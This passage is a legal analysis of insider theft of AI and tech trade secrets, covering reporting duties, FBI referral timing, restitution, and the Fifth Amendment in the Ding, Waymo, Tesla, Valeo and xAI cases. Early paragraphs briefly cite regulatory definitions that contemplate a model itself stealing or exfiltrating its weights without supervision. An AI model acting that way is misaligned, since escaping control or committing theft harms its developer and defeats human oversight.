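Under the state laws, an employee could take a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, to a competitor without triggering a report, as long as nobody died or got hurt. Most of what Linwei Ding took from Google concerned chips and the software that runs them, and no law in the table mentions either.

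Both states also require a report of harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can include the loss of more than $1 billion in property. Trade secrets could count as property, because the definition includes intangible things. But the model itself has to take part, for example by committing a theft without human supervision, so an engineer who copies chip designs worth $2 billion does not meet this condition.

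A developer in California has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, about a reportable incident that threatens someone with imminent death or serious injury. New York has the same rule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is the only duty in either law that might lead a company directly to the FBI. In New York, a large developer that fails to make a required report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

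The European code comes closer to covering insider theft. Its glossary defines exfiltration as the model itself or an "unauthorised actor" accessing or transferring weights from secure storage. An engineer whose job lets her open the weights might argue that she was authorized, even if she then copied them to a private account. The definition is probably meant to include her, since the code lists industrial spies and disgruntled employees among insider threats. But a company must report when its model's involvement "led to" a breach, which fits a model that escapes better than one that somebody steals. *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves open.

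Securities law adds few obligations for a privately held company, because the duty to disclose important events to investors falls mainly on companies with publicly traded securities. Google's parent and Apple are both publicly traded, but telling investors about a theft is not the same as referring it to the FBI.

### What the Justice Department asks for

The U.S. Department of Justice's guide for victims advises companies to contact law enforcement "right away" after detecting a theft, but doesn't give a number of days. Brand Protection Professional's *What to Expect When Your Intellectual Property is Stolen* recommends doing so "as soon as practical", which leaves time for a first look at the logs.

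The guide includes a nine-part checklist for trade secret cases. Several parts concern the company's security measures, but the questions about the secret itself are harder to answer. The company has to describe the secret, explain how it differs from anything in its patents, and estimate its value from the cost of developing it, the price paid for it or its fair market value. The company also has to report how many employees had access to the secret, and the two sides in Ding's case gave very different accounts of this.

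The department's remaining questions are about how the company discovered the theft, why it suspects this person, where he works now, and where the material might be. The department also asks whether the theft was meant to benefit a competitor or a foreign government, and what information supports that. A lawyer should answer this last question carefully, because the answer could influence whether agents treat the case as economic espionage. An engineer's nationality or a trip to see his parents is not evidence that he works for a government.

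Few companies could complete this checklist in a day, and the department asks only for as much as time allows. It acknowledges that victims rarely have a complete picture when they first discover a crime. It also warns that anything a victim writes, including an email to an agent, may later have to be disclosed to the other side in litigation. A short account of what the logs contain is therefore safer than an accusation. If a security manager writes that an engineer is "definitely a spy" and learns the next day that the engineer's boss had asked for the files, a defense lawyer could use the email.

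The department gives no advice on whether to confront the suspect before calling. It mentions interviews with suspects only to recommend recording them on tape or in writing. This is a serious omission, because an interview can quickly clear an innocent engineer, but it can also give a guilty engineer time to destroy evidence or, like Ding, book a flight.

When the logs already show large transfers of sensitive files with no business reason, the company should probably call the FBI before interviewing the suspect, so that agents can prepare to act if the interview alarms him. The company should still decide for itself whether to interview him and what to ask. If agents direct the interview, a court may treat his answers as statements to the government.

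A company can contact the nearest FBI field office or fill out an online form at the National IPR Coordination Center, a federal task force on intellectual property crime, according to *Report IP Crime to the National IPR Coordination Center*. If the suspect has a flight in two days, calling the field office is the better choice.

### Reasons to call early

The strongest reason to call the FBI early is that a suspect can leave the country. Google reportedly made its referral two days before Ding's planned flight, and Weibao Wang, the Apple engineer, flew to China within hours of a search. The Justice Department's guide mentions extradition among the government's tools, but a prosecutor in the Apple cases doubted that it would work with China. Calling is therefore most useful before the suspect leaves the United States.

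Even a suspect who does not flee can destroy evidence. Prosecutors say evidence was destroyed in the Ghandali case after Google's interview. A company can preserve its own logs, but it cannot compel access to an engineer's home or private account. According to the guide, early referral is the best way to secure evidence and keep open options such as search warrants and undercover work.

The department also said in 2018 that federal authorities could quickly preserve digital evidence in more than 80 countries. It did not list them, so they may not include China, where Ding was building his company. Preserving an account only keeps its contents from being lost, and investigators usually need a further legal step to read them.

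A company that plans to sue has another reason to call the FBI early. Agents may want to search the employee's home before he knows that anyone suspects him, and a lawsuit filed the day before would alert him. If the company and prosecutors talk beforehand, they can agree on when to search and when to sue. The company can generally give prosecutors what it learns in its own lawsuit, unless the judge has forbidden it.

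The government also has reasons to want reports. The FBI's *Intellectual Property Theft/Piracy*, a web page archived in 2021, describes cooperation with private companies as key to the bureau's work against intellectual property crime, which it says costs American businesses billions of dollars a year. That estimate includes piracy, so it is not a measure of insider theft. The Justice Department argues that prosecutors cannot recognize trends unless companies share information. That is a good argument for reporting, but most of the benefit goes to other companies, while the company that reports bears the burden.

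### Reasons to wait

The evidence may be too weak to justify calling the FBI. If the company with 100,000 employees in the earlier example referred every alert, it would report about 1,000 innocent people a year along with four thieves. Someone has to rule out ordinary explanations for an alert before the company refers it.

A premature referral can do serious harm to an innocent employee, and that harm is hard to undo. If an employer misreads a log, an engineer could face a dawn search like the one at Ding's home. Engineers born in China or Iran may face a greater risk, because a family visit can look like an escape plan to someone who already suspects them. The more a case depends on travel or nationality instead of file transfers, the longer the company should spend checking it before calling the FBI.

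Companies also worry about losing control of the case. A company can settle a lawsuit whenever the other side agrees, but it can't withdraw a prosecution. Prosecutors decide whom to charge, when, and with which crimes. They may want the company to keep quiet while they work, and a judge may pause the company's lawsuit until the criminal case is over. Some companies, including Waymo, have gone to civil court first.

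Helping the government also takes engineers' time. According to the guide, agents may ask the victim's staff to identify stolen files, compare source code with patents and scientific papers, attend a search under the agents' direction, or testify. A company may not be able to speed up the investigation by paying for the work, because federal law limits donations of money, property or services to law enforcement.

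A prosecution can also bring bad publicity. Prosecutors must prove that the company took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, so the defense has good reason to expose the company's security lapses in open court, as Ding's lawyers tried to do. A company with careless security may prefer to let a thief go quietly, but this spares it embarrassment only if he does not use what he took.

These concerns are reasons to avoid a hasty accusation, but most of them do not justify a long delay in calling the FBI. A lawyer can tell an agent what the company knows, and how little that is, while the security team keeps checking the logs. Agents may then act before the company is certain. I would accept that risk when a suspect has copied chip designs in bulk and is about to leave the country, but not when the company has only one unusual upload that his manager might quickly explain.

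### Protecting the secret in court

A company might also fear that a trial will expose the material it wants to protect. Section 1835 of Title 18 requires courts to issue whatever orders "may be necessary and appropriate to preserve the confidentiality of trade secrets". The Justice Department tells victims that its prosecutors generally use protective orders and other measures during the investigation and the prosecution. A protective order can bar the defense from sharing documents or using them outside the case. A judge can also seal exhibits so the public cannot read them.

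Prosecutors can limit exposure before the trial too. In the Ding indictment, they described the files by category, such as the design of a network card, without publishing the specifications. They may also need to reveal less if they charge attempt or conspiracy, since neither requires an actual trade secret. If the defendant pleads guilty, as Xiaolang Zhang did in the Apple case, no jury has to see the files.

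But section 1835 does not allow a secret trial. The same sentence requires a court's orders to follow the rules of procedure and evidence and all other applicable laws. A defendant must be able to challenge the claim that a document is secret, and his lawyers and experts can hardly do that without reading it. Jurors need enough detail to decide whether specialists elsewhere already knew the method. A more technical dispute therefore requires disclosing more of the secret to people outside the company.

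A protective order also can't prevent an unfavorable verdict. If Ding's lawyers are right, jurors in his case found that most of the alleged trade secrets were not proved. That finding would not make the documents public or establish that they were never secret, since the standard was proof beyond a reasonable doubt. But a future defendant could quote it. Before making a referral, a company should choose the documents it can defend as secrets rather than hand over everything the employee copied.

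### Who pays for the company's inquiry

An internal inquiry can be expensive, and the company usually cannot recover the money through the criminal case. In *Lagos v. United States* (2018), Sergio Lagos had used a company he controlled to defraud a lender of tens of millions of dollars. The lender spent nearly $5 million on lawyers, accountants and consultants while investigating the fraud and taking part in the company's bankruptcy. After Lagos pleaded guilty to wire fraud, the trial court ordered him to repay those fees. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that the restitution statute does not cover the costs of bankruptcy proceedings or of an investigation the victim undertakes on its own.

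The dispute was over the Mandatory Victims Restitution Act of 1996, which entitles victims to lost income and to the necessary costs, such as child care and travel, of "participation in the investigation or prosecution of the offense". The Supreme Court unanimously held that "investigation" means the government's investigation. Only the government conducts prosecutions, so "investigation", which appears beside "prosecution", probably refers to the government's work too. "Participation" would also be an odd word for a victim conducting its own inquiry. And the listed expenses are those of a person who misses work to help the authorities, not of a company that hires accountants.

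The lender had given its findings to the government, but the Court held that this did not make the cost of its private investigation a cost of participating in the government's. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2018) pointed out that the act does not cover expenses the victim incurred before joining the government's investigation.

Suppose a company spends $400,000 on forensic examiners and lawyers, then calls the FBI and spends another $100,000 helping agents identify files. This part of the restitution law doesn't cover the $400,000, but the company may recover some of the $100,000. If it called earlier, more of its spending might qualify. But spending after the call isn't automatically recoverable, because some of it may still be for the company's own inquiry.

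The Court did not decide whether a company can recover the cost of a private investigation that the government requested, as both SCOTUSblog's *Court adopts narrow reading of federal criminal restitution statute* and Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Rules That Costs of Internal Investigation Are Not Recoverable* (2018) noted. Getting such a request in writing before the examiners start could make the cost recoverable. But it would be risky, because the request could also turn the company's search into a government search, and a judge might then exclude the evidence.

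The ruling should not much change how corporate victims approach internal inquiries and referrals, although the law firm Winston & Strawn suggested in *The Path to Restitution After Lagos* that it might. The Court noted that more than 90 percent of criminal restitution goes uncollected, so a company that planned its inquiry around restitution would probably be disappointed. A lawsuit may be a better way to seek the money, particularly if a solvent competitor has used the files. The ruling is a small additional reason to call the FBI early, but it matters much less than whether the suspect has a plane ticket.

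### Thefts that companies never report

Nobody knows how many companies keep insider theft secret. Surveys count only thefts that companies have noticed and are willing to admit, and a company that hid a theft from the FBI may not disclose it in a survey either. Court cases are no better as a sample, because they include only thefts that somebody reported or sued over.

The Google cases show how a theft can stay hidden. Prosecutors do not describe a referral when Google caught Soroor Ghandali downloading files in June 2022. If Google had not detected her sister's uploads a year later, the public might never have heard about either sister. Ding's case might also have ended with his affidavit if nobody had tipped Google off.

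The new state laws will not fill this gap. California will publish anonymous summaries of critical safety incidents every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. But both states count stolen weights as such an incident only if someone is injured, so the summaries will not normally include an engineer who takes a model to a rival without hurting anyone.

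## Cases that began as lawsuits: Waymo, Tesla, Valeo and xAI

Waymo, Tesla and xAI each sued over files that an engineer had allegedly taken before moving to a competitor. Valeo also sued, but only after a German court had convicted its former engineer. A lawsuit lets a company question the rival that hired its engineer, which a referral to the FBI does not. But if prosecutors are also interested, the engineer may refuse to answer questions, and the company then loses its best witness.

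| | Waymo | Tesla | Valeo | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Anthony Levandowski | Guangzhi Cao | Mohammad Moniruzzaman | Xuechen Li |
| New employer | Uber | XMotors | Nvidia | OpenAI, which withdrew its offer |
| Whom the company sued | Uber | Cao | Nvidia | Li, then OpenAI |
| What came first | Lawsuit | Lawsuit | Criminal case | FBI search, by one day |
| Criminal result | Guilty plea, then a pardon | No known charge | Conviction | Investigation, no known charge |
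| Result of the lawsuit | Settlement, 2018 | Settlement, 2021 | Settlement, 2025 | Suit against OpenAI dismissed, 2026 |

### Waymo and the judge who called in prosecutors

Levandowski worked on Google's self-driving cars and specialized in lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. He left in January 2016 and founded Otto, a self-driving truck company that Uber bought later that year. In December 2016, as Google's car project was becoming Waymo, a parts supplier mistakenly copied a Waymo employee on an email. The email had a drawing attached of an Uber lidar circuit board, which Waymo thought looked like its own.

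Waymo sued in February 2017. It accused Levandowski of downloading more than 14,000 confidential files shortly before he resigned, according to World IP Review's *Judge seeks criminal probe in Waymo v Uber clash* (2017). The circuit board drawing and the download were much stronger evidence together than either was alone, because two engineers can design similar boards independently and Levandowski's job had given him access to the files.

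Waymo sued Uber rather than Levandowski, whose employment agreements required private arbitration of disputes. His lawyers soon told the court that he would not testify or hand over documents, because his answers might be used to prosecute him. IndustryWeek's *Waymo's Case Against Uber Sent by Judge to US Prosecutors* (2017) reported that a criminal inquiry had been possible for weeks. Uber could not refuse in the same way, because corporations have no right against self-incrimination.

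On May 11, 2017, Judge William Alsup asked federal prosecutors to investigate a possible theft of trade secrets, based on the evidence Waymo had supplied so far. In his one-paragraph *Order of Referral to United States Attorney*, he took no position on whether they should bring charges, calling that "a decision entirely up to the United States Attorney" (Alsup, 2017).

A judge's referral doesn't bind prosecutors, but Alsup's carried more weight than a company's complaint about a competitor because he had read sworn statements and exhibits that the public could not see. Lawyers and law professors quoted in Fox Business' *Uber's Driverless Cars Are Clouded by Possible Federal Probe* said the referral had little, if any, precedent in a civil trade secret case, and took it as a sign that he saw strong evidence of theft. Prosecutors might have investigated without the referral, since newspapers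 were following the lawsuit closely.

Alsup also partly granted Waymo's request for an injunction that day and rejected Uber's argument that the dispute belonged in arbitration, according to Reuters' *Judge Calls For Criminal Probe Into Alleged Trade Secrets Theft* (2017). Uber fired Levandowski at the end of the month because he refused to cooperate with its inquiry, though his silence may have protected him from prosecutors.

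The lawsuit also brought out a forensic report that Levandowski had tried to keep from Waymo. Before the Otto purchase, a forensic firm had interviewed him and examined his devices. He tried to withhold the firm's report partly by invoking the right against self-incrimination, but lost on appeal in September 2017. The right protects people from being forced to speak, and he had spoken to the firm voluntarily.

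Prosecutors helped Waymo in turn. On November 22, 2017, as the trial approached, the US Attorney's Office told Alsup in a letter that its criminal investigation had included an interview with Richard Jacobs, a former Uber employee whose allegations about the company seemed relevant to Waymo's claims. Jacobs's lawyer had set out the allegations in a 37-page letter to an Uber lawyer in May. Alsup postponed the trial so that Waymo could investigate. If there had been no criminal inquiry, Waymo might have gone to trial without knowing about the 37-page letter.

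Uber settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial, for stock worth about $245 million. A grand jury indicted Levandowski in August 2019 on 33 counts of theft and attempted theft of trade secrets. He pleaded guilty to one count in 2020, and Alsup, who also presided over the criminal case, sentenced him to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence. The pardon did not cancel his civil debts, which included an arbitration award to Google of about $179 million.

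### Tesla's settlement with Guangzhi Cao

Cao left Tesla for XMotors, the American arm of the Chinese carmaker Xpeng, in January 2019. Xiaolang Zhang, the Apple engineer, had planned to join the same company eight months earlier. TechNode (2020) reported that Cao became head of perception, the software a car uses to recognize its surroundings.

Former Tesla engineer Cao Guangzhi uploaded 300,000 files and directories to his personal iCloud account, including source code for Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, according to Pandaily's *Tesla Settles Two-year IP Dispute with Former Engineer Cao Guangzhi*. Tesla sued him in 2019. The South China Morning Post reported that the company claimed he kept the copies after he resigned, violating state and federal law and his agreements with Tesla.

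Cao admitted the uploads from the start, so the dispute was mainly about what he did with the files afterward. Tesla sought evidence from XMotors, although it had not sued the company. In 2020 Judge Vince Chhabria, who later presided over Linwei Ding's trial, ordered Xpeng to produce its self-driving source code and the related logs, TechNode (2020) reported. But he refused to order the company to hand over images of several executives' work computers, including the chief executive's, because they worked for the Chinese operation, not XMotors. A company that sues in California may therefore be unable to examine the computers it most wants to see.

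Chhabria also denied Tesla access to grand jury material. He thought the request was disproportionate at that stage, especially because it might interfere with "an ongoing criminal prosecution", a concern the US Attorney had raised. This was probably the case against Zhang over Apple's secrets, which was pending in the same federal district. If so, that case limited what Tesla could learn about the company that had recruited both engineers.

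Tesla and Cao settled in April 2021. NDTV reported that Cao paid Tesla, but the amount is not public. CnEVPost (2021) reported that he also had to apologize and admit the upload. He maintained that he had tried to delete the code before leaving, that he had kept any remaining copies by accident, and that he had never shared the code with Xpeng or used it for Xpeng's benefit.

A neutral reviewer compared the two companies' code and found no Tesla technology in Xpeng's driver-assistance system, according to InsideEVs' *Comparison Of Source Codes Proves Xpeng Didn't Use Tesla IP*. XMotors made a slightly weaker claim, that Tesla had "failed to show any credible evidence" that XMotors ever possessed the files. Comparing code is a poor way to find an idea that an engineer has rewritten from scratch, though it works well for finding copied passages.

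Prosecutors do not appear to have charged Cao. He said he had tried and failed to delete the files, which would have made it hard for prosecutors to show that he meant to benefit anyone else, unless they had evidence that he used the code. Tesla had less to prove in its lawsuit, because breaking a promise to return company files could be enough for a contract claim.

### Valeo's screenshot and the German police

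Moniruzzaman moved from Valeo to Nvidia in 2021, while the two companies were working on the same project for Mercedes-Benz, so his new job put him in video meetings with his former colleagues. In one meeting he shared his screen, then minimized his slides and revealed a file of Valeo's source code, according to the complaint quoted by BNN Bloomberg. The Valeo employees recognized it and took a screenshot before he noticed.

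Valeo then audited its own systems. Silicon Republic's *Nvidia sued for ‘stealing’ trade secrets from German arm of Valeo* quotes Valeo's allegation that the audit confirmed he had downloaded all of the source code for its parking and driving assistance before he left. Like Google with Ding, Valeo apparently had records of the copying but looked at them only after someone noticed something suspicious elsewhere.

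The police acted before Nvidia knew anything was wrong, if Nvidia's lawyers are right. TweakTown's *NVIDIA hires ex-Valeo staffer, who gets busted with trade secrets* describes a letter in which the lawyers said Nvidia learned of the matter on May 19, 2022, when Moniruzzaman, the former Valeo employee, called to say that he was under criminal investigation and that police had taken his laptop and phone. If Valeo had confronted Nvidia first, someone might have warned him. According to Valeo, police who searched his home found Valeo documents and hardware pinned to his office walls.

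A Stuttgart court convicted him of infringing business secrets and ordered him to pay €14,400 in September 2023. Valeo referred to a "penalty order", a German procedure for less serious offenses in which a prosecutor asks a judge to impose a penalty in writing, without a trial. The order becomes a conviction unless the accused objects within two weeks. The United States has no close federal equivalent, and a conviction there for trade secret theft requires a trial or a guilty plea in open court. The German procedure is quicker and keeps technical details out of a public courtroom. But the penalty was small compared with the millions, perhaps hundreds of millions, of dollars that Valeo claimed Nvidia had saved.

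German law also lets a victim's lawyer apply to inspect the prosecution's file, which may explain how Valeo was able to describe the search in such detail. An American company usually has to wait for an indictment or a trial to learn what agents found, as Tesla's failed request for grand jury material suggests.

Valeo sued Nvidia in California in November 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that Valeo wanted damages, an injunction against using or disclosing its secrets, and a declaration that Nvidia had no right to use Valeo's research. Moniruzzaman's conviction in Germany was strong evidence that he had taken the code, but Nvidia had not been a party to that case and could still deny using the code.

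Nvidia had put the engineer on leave, fired him and tried to remove his contributions from its software, according to the legal database Midpage (2025). Valeo argued that the clean-up was incomplete and that tainted code remained accessible. Removing one engineer's entries is easier than removing whatever his colleagues may have built on them or learned from them. The companies settled on undisclosed terms in December 2025, a month before the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Settles Trade Secrets Case Over Engineer Who Stole Data* (2025).

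### xAI's two weeks with Xuechen Li

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped train its language model, Grok. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) is the main account of what he did, so the following are allegations. In July 2025 he received about $7 million from selling company stock. On July 25, the day the last of the money arrived, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. He renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later to join OpenAI.

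On August 1, his last day, Li signed a certificate stating that he had returned all of xAI's documents. The certificate also gave xAI the right to inspect his personal systems, but the company accepted his statement without inspecting them. It discovered the upload on August 11 during a routine review of logs from its security software, even though Li had tried to erase the traces on his laptop. That was 17 days after the copying, much sooner than Google discovered Ding's uploads.

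xAI emailed Li a demand for the files that same day. He then changed the password to the account that held them.

Li hired a criminal defense lawyer and met xAI's lawyers on August 14 and 15. With his own lawyer present, he admitted in a handwritten statement and in conversation that he had taken the files and tried to hide it. On August 18 he signed an agreement letting xAI's experts copy and search his accounts and devices, and in return xAI held off suing. xAI then discovered that he had left out the password for the most important account and had not listed all his accounts. His lawyers replied that he did not remember the password, which he had changed a week earlier.

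FBI agents searched Li's home, car, hotel room and person on August 27, the day before xAI sued, according to his court filings, as described in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. They took three phones, several computers, notebooks, bank receipts and a flash drive. xAI probably referred the case to the FBI, since few other people knew about the upload. The timing also fits the Justice Department's advice to let agents search before a lawsuit alerts the suspect, though Li had already known for 16 days that xAI had found him out.

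Judge Rita Lin signed a modified version of xAI's draft order on September 2. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days, provide his passwords, and list every place where he had stored xAI's confidential information. He had seven days to answer written questions under oath and ten days to sit for a deposition, where a lawyer would question him under oath before trial. Lin also barred him from deleting anything and from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that all its information was gone.

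Li's lawyer accepted at the hearing that some order was inevitable. But he objected that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself, and that others would require access to electronics the FBI had already seized, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

### What an engineer can refuse to say

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from compelling people to be witnesses against themselves in a criminal case. People can also refuse to answer questions in a civil case if a truthful answer could help prosecutors build a case against them. The protection applies even before charges are filed, but the risk of prosecution must be real. Li showed this easily because the FBI had already carried out four searches.

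Unlike in a criminal trial, jurors in a civil trial may often treat a defendant's refusal to answer as evidence against him. The Supreme Court recognized this in *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), although the Ninth Circuit requires other evidence of the fact in question. If xAI asked Li whether he had uploaded Grok's source code and he refused to answer, a jury could combine his refusal with xAI's logs and conclude that he had. Refusing to answer is therefore safest for an engineer when the company has little other evidence.

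The right against self-incrimination covers testimony more than documents. Li wrote or copied the files before anyone compelled him to hand them over, so their contents are not protected. But handing over a file can amount to testimony that it exists, that he has it, and that it is the one xAI means. A list of every account where he stored xAI's data would clearly be testimony, because he would have to write it. Courts disagree about whether the right protects people from having to disclose passwords.

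Lin divided her order to address this. The bans on deleting evidence, using xAI's files and working for a competitor did not seem to her to raise a Fifth Amendment problem. She gave Li one day to identify which of the remaining parts he refused to obey. His lawyers invoked his Fifth Amendment right against many of xAI's requests and argued that the company had designed those requests to give law enforcement a "link in the chain."

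On September 9 Lin ruled that Li had to attend his deposition and respond to xAI's requests, but could invoke his Fifth Amendment right question by question, according to Beck Reed Riden. Li would probably have to say when he worked at xAI, but could refuse to say which account he used on July 25. Lin also allowed xAI to seek evidence from third parties immediately. Records from a cloud storage company might show which account he used, and the Fifth Amendment doesn't let him stop another company from producing its own records.

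The two halves of her order were linked. The ban on working at a competitor was to last until xAI confirmed that Li no longer had any of its information. If he used his constitutional right to withhold his accounts, xAI could not confirm that, and he would stay out of work in his field for as long as the order remained in force. That is a heavy burden, though the alternative was to let him start at a rival with the files still in his possession.

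Li's earlier admissions may matter more than his later refusals to answer. He made them to a private company with a lawyer present, so the Fifth Amendment probably does not keep them out of a criminal trial. However, Federal Rule of Evidence 408 generally excludes statements made while negotiating over a disputed claim, and its wording suggests that this also applies in criminal cases if the negotiation was with a private party. In its complaint, xAI repeatedly called the August meetings "negotiations", so Li's lawyers could argue that the rule covers his admissions. Prosecutors could reply that nothing was in dispute when he admitted taking the files.

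The lawsuit against OpenAI was over within ten months of the searches, but no charges against Li appear to have become public by October 2026. Prosecutors may still be pursuing the case. More than two years passed between Alsup's referral and Levandowski's indictment, and a court can keep an indictment sealed, as it did with Apple's Weibao Wang.

### When a judge pauses the lawsuit

An engineer in Li's position would often want the civil case paused until the criminal one ends, but the Constitution does not require a judge to pause it. In *Keating v. Office of Thrift Supervision* (1995), the Ninth Circuit told judges to consider how far the two cases overlap, how a delay would harm the plaintiff, the burden on the defendant, the court's schedule, and the interests of third parties and the public. The argument for a pause is usually strongest after an indictment, when the charges are known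 and a criminal trial is approaching.

A trade secret owner has an unusually good argument against waiting, because a stolen design can do more damage every month that a competitor uses it, whereas the injury in a car crash lawsuit has already happened. A judge can reduce this problem by pausing depositions while keeping the injunction in force. The company would then be protected from further use of the files, but it might wait years for compensation and would learn little about where copies had gone.

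Prosecutors sometimes want the civil case paused as well. A defendant in a federal criminal case can rarely question the government's witnesses before trial, but can depose them if there is also a civil case. If an engineer's lawyers learned in a deposition that the company's forensic examiner had recorded the wrong time zone, they could prepare to cross-examine her about it at the criminal trial. The US Attorney's objection in Tesla's case reflected a similar worry about evidence leaving prosecutors' control.

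### Forensic orders and the risk of deleting evidence

Court-ordered searches can help a prosecution in ways the company may not intend. An order against deletion makes destroying files riskier for the engineer, because a judge can hold him in contempt even if prosecutors never charge him. A forensic image made early in the lawsuit may preserve messages that would be gone by the time of an indictment. Prosecutors can then seek the image with a subpoena or warrant, although the engineer may object to how the company obtained it.

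But deleting the company's files can also destroy evidence, as it can when an employee deletes them and swears to it in an affidavit. The examination that Lin authorized was meant to "identify, remediate, and/or delete" xAI's information, so prosecutors would want the examiner to make a complete copy first. The FBI had already seized many of Li's devices, which reduced this danger, but online accounts can still change after a seizure.

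If xAI's experts did the searching, they would inevitably see Li's private messages and possibly his letters to his lawyers. Lin limited the order to devices and accounts Li had created or used since joining xAI. If Li claimed attorney-client privilege, he could have a third party copy a device and produce the contents with redactions. Tesla and Xpeng discussed using a neutral reviewer because neither wanted to show its source code to a competitor.

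### The problem of proving that a rival used the files

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that it had recruited xAI employees to obtain trade secrets. Eight engineers and executives had allegedly left for OpenAI in quick succession, and xAI accused two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of copying source code. OpenAI replied that Li had never started work, because it had withdrawn his offer, and that Fraiture had deleted his copies before joining.

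Lin dismissed the suit on February 24, 2026. She wrote that xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees, but that allegations about "the conduct of OpenAI itself" were "notably absent", according to MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026). Several people had left xAI around the same time after talking to the same recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. That could fit either a plan to steal code or ordinary recruiting.

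The restraining order against Li may have weakened xAI's case against OpenAI. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer at Beck Reed Riden, describes this as a drawback of xAI's early success, because Li never worked at OpenAI and so nobody could infer that the company had used his files. But the order came in September, and OpenAI said it withdrew its job offer shortly after Li accepted it, which he had done by August 1, so the order may have made little difference. A company that has just lost its source code would also be unwise to let the suspect start work at a rival to improve a later lawsuit.

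xAI asked for six months to investigate further. Lin refused in March, saying that it should have investigated the facts before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). She dismissed the suit again on June 15, this time without permission to amend it. Asking a new hire to talk about past work was not the same as encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) summarized her reasoning.

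Valeo got much further against Nvidia, probably because Moniruzzaman had worked there on a competing product with Valeo's code on his screen. Without such an accident, a company has to infer from the outside that a rival is using its code. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a self-driving-car company accused former executives of taking its source code to a rival, AllRide. AllRide demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after one of them left, and WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual position on the roof, where it would have to be for WeRide's code to work. The judge found this evidence persuasive enough to grant a preliminary injunction.

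This kind of inference is harder with a language model. A model might be better because of stolen training code, more computing power or a researcher's good idea, and a user can't tell which by typing questions into it. Tishler recommends examining a rival's products, papers and patents before suing. A conviction of Li would have helped the case against OpenAI less than she suggests. She thinks it would have transformed the case by establishing that a theft took place, but a conviction would bind Li and not OpenAI. Lin dismissed the suit because of what xAI failed to allege about OpenAI, not because she doubted that Li had taken the files.

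## What the FBI can do that a company cannot

xAI had to ask a judge to make Xuechen Li hand over his passwords, and Li could reply that his answers might incriminate him. FBI agents had already taken his phones and computers without his agreement. A company can study its own records for as long as it likes, but the best evidence of what an engineer kept, opened or passed on is usually in his home, on his phone or in his private accounts. Federal investigators can search all of these if they meet the legal standard for each one.

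### Searching a home

To search a home, agents need a warrant, which requires probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. An agent sets out the facts in a sworn statement, and a magistrate judge decides without hearing from the suspect. Under Rule 41 in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure*, the judge must issue the warrant if the statement shows probable cause. Agents may then look for evidence, stolen goods, and anything the suspect used or meant to use in the crime.

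A company's records often supply much of the probable cause for a warrant. By January 5, 2024, Google had found Linwei Ding's earlier uploads and learned about his presentation in Beijing. Those facts were probably the core of the FBI's warrant application. An alert from monitoring software alone would have been far too weak, since most such alerts are false.

The warrant has to describe the place agents may search and the things they may take. They usually remove whole computers and phones and search them later, because going through a hard drive takes too long to do on site. They must carry out the warrant between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. unless the judge finds good cause for a night search. The search of Ding's home began at about 6 a.m.

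A home search can also turn up things that nobody thought to ask about. Agents reportedly found Xiaolang Zhang's second laptop in a laundry hamper and the Ghandali sisters' external drive in a bedroom closet. Apple and Google could not have found these devices by studying their own logs.

### Getting into private accounts

A warrant to search a suspect's house does not cover data the suspect keeps on a provider's servers. Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, the government needs a warrant to make a provider hand over the contents of stored messages up to 180 days old. The statute's text allows weaker orders for older messages and for files a customer merely stores online. But in 2010 the Sixth Circuit held that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of emails, and federal investigators have generally obtained one since.

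The FBI obtained a warrant for both of Ding's accounts, although his main series of uploads was at least 256 days old by then. With this kind of warrant, the provider copies the account and sends the copy to the investigators, and no agent has to be present.

Information about an account is easier to get than its contents. Investigators can get the customer's name, payment details and login times with a subpoena. For most other records, such as the addresses the customer wrote to, they need a court order based on specific facts. These records can show who controls an account in someone else's name.

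Agents can also ask a provider to preserve an account before they have a court order. The provider must then keep the records for 90 days, and the government can extend this once for another 90, according to the text of the law published by J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher. This gives investigators time to apply for a warrant without worrying that the suspect will empty the account.

A company that sues can subpoena a provider for login records, but federal law does not let the provider give the company the contents of a customer's messages. The company has to get those from the account holder, who may refuse or may delete them. The law does let a provider disclose contents to protect its own rights or property. Google also ran Ding's private accounts, so it might have argued that this exception let it open them and give the files to the FBI, but the warrant made that argument unnecessary.

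### Grand jury subpoenas

A federal grand jury is a group of 16 to 23 citizens who decide whether to indict. It can also issue subpoenas ordering people to testify or produce documents, and it does not need probable cause to do so. In practice, prosecutors choose whom to subpoena. In *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a judge should reject a challenge to a subpoena's relevance unless there is "no reasonable possibility" that the material will help the investigation.

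Subpoenas help the FBI trace money and check what people have said. Bank records can show whether an engineer received a second salary, and a former colleague can explain what the engineer asked her to do. A witness can still invoke the Fifth Amendment, and the FBI still needs a warrant for someone's emails, not just a subpoena for documents.

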